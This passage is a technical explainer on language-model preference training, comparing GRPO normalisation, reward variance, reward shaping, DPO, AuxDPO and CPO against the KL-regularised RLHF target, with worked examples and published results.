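Subtracting the group's average reward removes any prompt-only term exactly in every group, not just on average. Because the group average includes the response's own reward, subtracting it also slightly shrinks the expected gradient of the reward. With 16 responses and no division, the gradient shrinks by a sixteenth, which has the same effect on the target as raising beta by a fifteenth.

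The division has a much larger effect. It removes the scale of the reward, so doubling every reward changes nothing, although it would change the target of J. It also gives each prompt its own weight. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy answers correctly with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is close to

    sqrt( p (1 − p) )

The reward then has a weight of 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. With groups of G responses, the average weight can't exceed sqrt(G − 1), which is 3.87 for G = 16, because groups whose answers are all right or all wrong give no signal.

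GRPO's drift penalty is a separate term in the loss, and the division doesn't apply to it. The balance between reward and penalty therefore shifts as the policy improves, and training settles at a different policy. The table shows this for one prompt with beta = 1, an exact KL penalty and groups of 16, ignoring GRPO's clipping of large updates.

| Reference policy's success rate | Success rate under the target of J | Where normalised training settles |
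|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.2% | about 44% |
| 50% | 73.1% | about 97% |

Adding a prompt-only term to GRPO does not change the policy GRPO aims at, but that policy differs from the KL-regularised target even without the term.

### Reward variance and flat objectives

A baseline reduces the noise in the gradient, but learning can also be slow because the gradient is small. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* through reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's responses to a prompt. (This differs from the variance of a gradient estimate.) If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same reward, shifting probability between them barely changes the expected reward, so the objective is nearly flat.

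Their Theorem 1 gives a lower limit on the time that training with exact gradients needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. The limit scales as the starting reward variance, averaged over prompts, to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the limit ten times as long. The limit holds for any measure of reward, including the true reward that the reward model is meant to imitate.

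The limit on training speed doesn't depend on whether the reward model ranks responses correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to raise the true reward, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores a single good response far above all others. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, because a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

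To test this, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, and trained Pythia 2.8B with RLOO on several substitutes. They built one substitute by compressing the true reward, which kept the ranking of responses but made the differences between their rewards smaller. The table compares four of the rewards, all rescaled to a common range.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's responses |
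|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on UltraFeedback's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a substitute could even raise the true reward more than training on the true reward did, but with longer training on a substitute, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Across the six substitutes, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.397 with accuracy, and 0.940 with the average of the two measures. Six reward models are few for a correlation, but the compressed reward alone shows that higher accuracy does not guarantee faster improvement.

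This experiment doesn't fully isolate the speed of learning. Compressing a reward also changes the KL-regularised target, because it shrinks the differences between rewards while the drift penalty stays the same. Some of the slow progress may therefore come from a target that is closer to the reference model. Multiplying both the reward and beta by the same constant would keep the target unchanged, but it has the same effect on a plain gradient step as multiplying the learning rate by that constant.

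A term that leaves the target unchanged can't steepen a flat objective, because adding the same number to every response's reward doesn't change the reward variance. In the three-response example, the variance under the reference policy is 0.49 whether or not 5 is added to each reward. To steepen the objective without changing the learning rate or the starting policy, a developer has to change the differences between rewards, which changes the target.

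### A test with an ideal potential

Shaping can still help a critic. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which nobody knows for a real language task. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, had it for a trading game with a known mathematical solution. A broker fills clients' orders and trades in the market to control the resulting inventory. One client has private information about future prices, while the others trade at random. A PPO agent plays the broker for 5,000 steps with no discount.

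They used the solved game's value function V* as the potential. It is zero at the end and every game starts from the same state, so the ranking of strategies stays the same. The expected shaped reward for one step is

    −(positive constant for that step) × ( chosen trading speed − optimal trading speed )²

This is about as clear a signal as a learner could get. It gives an immediate penalty for every departure from the best action.

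Wong and Campajola trained five pairs of agents, each pair with the same initial weights and market paths. Shaping raised the payoff in three of the five pairs and raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. In their main comparison, unshaped PPO had a payoff of −7.06, compared with 0.13 for the optimal strategy limited to the allowed trading speeds. The interval therefore includes both closing this gap and widening it by about 70%. Five pairs are too few to conclude that shaping doesn't work, but they do show that an ideal potential doesn't guarantee success.

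The network could represent the optimal strategy. When Wong and Campajola trained it directly on the optimal actions, in a version of the game without random orders, its typical error was about 2 units of trading speed, on a range from −100 to 100. PPO's error with random orders was about 20. The unshaped agent's critic also picked the better of two nearby actions in only 51.7% of 120 comparisons.

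Shaping raised the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75%. The next state depends on random price signals and orders, so V* at the next state is random too, and shaping adds this randomness to each reward. Text generation doesn't have this problem, because each token leads to exactly one next state. The result is a reason to be careful when shaping rewards for language models, but it doesn't show that the same thing will happen there.

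A simpler change in the same study, multiplying every reward by 100, did much more damage. It leaves the best strategy unchanged because the game has no drift penalty, but it lowered the payoff for all five seeds, by an average of 29.24 (95% interval 24.54 to 33.93).

### When the model cannot represent the target

Even with exact gradients and unlimited labels, two methods with the same target can train different policies if the network can't represent that target. RLHF maximises J, which equals a constant minus beta KL( pi || pi* ), so it aims for the policy with the smallest divergence from the target among those the network can represent. DPO measures closeness differently. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it chooses the policy whose implicit rewards best predict the labels, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. If the network can represent the target, both measures are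 zero there and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the policy DPO chooses depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

Their example has the same rewards as the running example once a constant is subtracted, 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The network has a single parameter, theta, and can represent only the policies

    ( exp(theta), exp(−theta), 1 ) / ( sum of the three )

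It can make A more likely only by making B less likely. Gopalan and colleagues analyse the example for large beta, but one can also solve it for beta = 1 with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels.

| Training | Policy (A, B, C) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.000 |
| DPO, only A with C | (0.665, 0.090, 0.245) | 0.845 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | (0.205, 0.481, 0.314) | 1.167 |
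| DPO, only A with B | (0.186, 0.506, 0.307) | 1.199 |
| DPO, only B with C | (0.016, 0.867, 0.117) | 1.750 |
| RLHF with the true reward | (0.091, 0.664, 0.245) | 1.418 |

If people compare only A with C, the network can learn that A is better in only one way, which nearly eliminates the best response. The average reward then falls below that of the untrained policy. RLHF with the true reward can't cause this drop, because it can always choose the reference policy, which has no drift penalty. The same problem appears if people compare all three pairs but compare A with C far more often than the others, so having comparisons that link all the responses isn't enough to prevent it.

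This comparison favors RLHF because Gopalan and colleagues assume that RLHF learns the reward correctly. A reward model is also a network, and if it can't represent the true reward, the reward it learns will depend on the preference comparisons it is trained on as well.

A term that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimal policy, even when the network cannot represent every policy, because the proofs hold for any set of policies. Some terms added to the loss leave the unrestricted optimum unchanged only because that optimum also minimises them. If the network cannot represent that optimum, these terms can change which of the policies it can represent is best.

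### How AuxDPO tries to reach the RLHF solution

AuxDPO adds an adjustable number, delta, to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. To keep these numbers from replacing what the policy should learn, its penalty limits the squared length of

    average of delta(x,y) × gradient of log pi_ref(y|x)

The penalty has this form because the reward affects the first step of RLHF away from the reference policy only through the average of r(x,y) times this gradient. If that average is zero for some part of the reward, that part does not affect the step, so the deltas can fit it while the policy fits the rest.

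In the example, the condition requires A and B to have the same delta, so only theta = −0.5/beta reproduces the true reward, whichever pairs people compared most. For large beta this matches the RLHF solution, as Gopalan and colleagues prove in general. But at beta = 1, AuxDPO gives B a probability of 0.506, while RLHF gives it 0.664. Developers usually use small values of beta, where the guarantee may not apply.

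The practical version of AuxDPO usually trains a language model with far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients for different responses will normally be linearly independent. Then only deltas of zero satisfy the condition exactly, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. Any benefit over DPO must come from a penalty weak enough to let the deltas break the condition slightly.

The benchmark results are nonetheless good. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B either on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on held-out MMLU-Pro questions. Without preference training, the model scored 25.4.

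| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

They also measured how often three models ranked the preferred response above the rejected one on MMLU-Pro and RewardBench 2, another preference benchmark. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve comparisons and beat every other method in eleven. The main experiments don't include RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO's gains over DPO come from moving towards the RLHF solution.

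### What sparse labels do to the reference policy

Many preference datasets have one pair and one label for each prompt. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) points out that the reference policy and beta then don't affect which policies minimise the DPO loss, since any policy that never gives the rejected response minimises it. In practice, the trained model still resembles the reference because training starts there and stops early.

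Such limits on training can make DPO and RLHF produce different policies even when their optima agree. Hu and colleagues trained a policy over three responses with each objective, adding the same multiple of the policy's squared norm to both as a stand-in for weight decay. The two policies were nearly identical without this penalty and moved considerably apart as its weight grew. The objectives share an optimum but curve differently around it, so the same penalty moves each policy by a different amount.

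Hu and colleagues also propose a preservation criterion. If the reference policy is already ideal for some prompts and poor for others, training should improve it where it is poor without changing it where it is ideal. Their Theorem 1 shows that DPO, IPO and a wide family of related losses can't do this. If any of these losses improves the policy where it was poor, it makes the policy worse where it was ideal.

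The result depends on what "ideal" means. For Hu and colleagues, the ideal policy matches people's preferences in proportion. If 73.1% of people prefer B to A, B should have 73.1% of the combined probability of A and B. In the running example, the ideal policy is (0.245, 0.665, 0.090), which is also DPO's target without a reference policy when beta is 1. If the reference policy already equals this ideal and beta is 1, the KL-regularised target is (0.117, 0.867, 0.016). DPO moves towards that target because the objective favours higher reward, so the theorem is an objection to the target, not evidence that training misses it.

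Their own loss has a different target by design:

    log( 1 + pi(y_l|x) / pi(y_w|x) ) + lambda KL( pi_ref || pi )

With enough labels, the preference-matching policy minimises the first term and the reference policy minimises the second. On a good prompt these are the same policy, so training keeps the model there whatever lambda is. On a bad prompt the optimum lies between them. In a small test with one good and one bad prompt, this loss was the only one of the four compared that met the criterion. A developer may prefer this target if they want answers to vary in proportion to people's tastes, but will not if they want the best answer each time.

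### Whether the equivalence of DPO and RLHF depends on the reference policy

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* makes a stronger claim about DPO's optimum. Its Theorem 3.5 asserts that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair in the dataset,

    log( pi_ref(y_w|x) / pi_ref(y_l|x) ) > −( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) / beta

The condition is that the RLHF target gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. It fails when the reference policy makes the rejected response so much more likely that the reward can't make up the difference.

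In this example, a prompt has two responses, y1 and y2. The reference policy gives y1 a probability of 10% and y2 a probability of 90%, and beta is 1. 73.1% of people prefer y1, so its reward is 1 higher than y2's. The log odds of y1 under the reference policy are −2.197, which is below −1, so the condition fails. The RLHF target gives y1 a probability of 23.2%. The table shows the DPO loss for several policies under two assumptions about the labels.

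| Probability of y1 | Loss if 73.1% of labels favour y1 | Loss if every label favours y1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference policy) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 23.2% (RLHF target) | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 50% | 0.696 | 0.105 |
| 90% | 1.194 | 0.012 |

When labels follow the Bradley-Terry frequencies, the DPO loss is lowest at the RLHF target, even though the condition fails. Moving past the target to 50% would raise the loss above its value before training. If every label favours y1, the loss keeps falling towards zero and DPO moves the policy past the target.

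The proof of the "only if" half is valid only when the labels are unanimous. In the proof, shifting a little probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, starting at the RLHF target, lowers the loss on the pair. This calculation omits the labels from people who chose the other response. At Bradley-Terry frequencies, the shift raises the loss on those labels by as much as it lowers the loss on the others, to first order. This balance makes DPO training settle at the target policy, and because the loss is curved, a small shift in either direction slightly raises the total loss.

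The proof of this half also never uses the fact that the condition is violated. It would work equally well for a pair that satisfies the condition, and would then contradict the theorem's other half, in which the RLHF target minimises the DPO loss. That other half assumes labels at Bradley-Terry frequencies, so the full proof changes its assumption about the labels between the two halves.

Whether the reference policy favours the preferred responses doesn't determine whether DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. With Bradley-Terry labels, enough comparisons and an unrestricted policy, they have the same optimum whatever the reference policy prefers. With one label per pair, their optima generally differ, even when the reference policy favours all the preferred responses.

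The paper is right that the target itself can favour responses that most people reject. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at beta = 0.1, it finds that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition. The exact figure depends on the scale of the reward scores. The average reward difference divided by beta was 0.20, so the average difference was 0.02, which as a Bradley-Terry reward would mean people were almost evenly split. But a larger scale wouldn't remove the problem, because the log odds under the reference policy had a standard deviation of 46.69. If the log odds are roughly normally distributed and the reward difference were 1, about 37% of pairs would still violate the condition.

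### Forcing the policy to prefer the preferred response

A developer who dislikes such a target can change it. The paper's constrained objective adds a reward for agreeing with the labels:

    J(pi) + gamma × (average of log pi(y_w|x) − log pi(y_l|x) over the dataset)

Here gamma is a weight, not a discount factor. The added term rewards a high probability ratio between the two responses, regardless of which response the reference policy makes more likely, so it changes the target policy by design.

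As written, however, this objective has no maximum. If a response loses more comparisons than it wins, the added term grows without limit as that response's probability approaches zero, while the drift penalty stays finite. The paper treats the objective as strictly concave, but it isn't, because minus a logarithm is convex. In the two-response example with every label favouring y1 and gamma = 0.01, the objective has a local maximum where y1's probability is 24.2%, close to the old target, but it rises without limit once that probability passes about 99.9%.

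The training loss avoids this by using a fixed margin. The method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts

    gamma ( 1/pi_ref(y_w|x) + 1/pi_ref(y_l|x) )

from the preferred response's lead inside the DPO loss. This margin follows the label, so it has the same drawbacks as a constant margin when labels disagree. It is also enormous for text of normal length. For two responses of 200 tokens, each token with probability 0.5, the margin at the recommended gamma of 0.25 would be about 8 × 10^59. The code presumably rescales the probabilities.

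The paper also proposes, but doesn't test, a version with an explicit constraint, which describes the intended target better. It maximises J among policies for which log pi(y_w|x) − log pi(y_l|x) is at least a chosen positive number for every pair. In the two-response example, this raises the probability of y1 from 23.2% to just over 50% and lowers the original J by about 0.17. Lowering beta below 0.455 would also make y1 the more likely response. The constraint can't be satisfied if two people label the same pair differently, since each response would have to be more likely than the other.

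The paper reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.57% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.09% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%, with 90% intervals of about two points either way.

CPO's advantage over DPO was larger when the reference policy was bad. The researchers made three bad reference policies by training the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran each method on the rest. DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.23%, 15.48% and 15.98%, and CPO's were 27.60%, 27.35% and 24.34%. The value of a drift penalty depends on the quality of the reference policy, so the developers had good reason to want a different target here.
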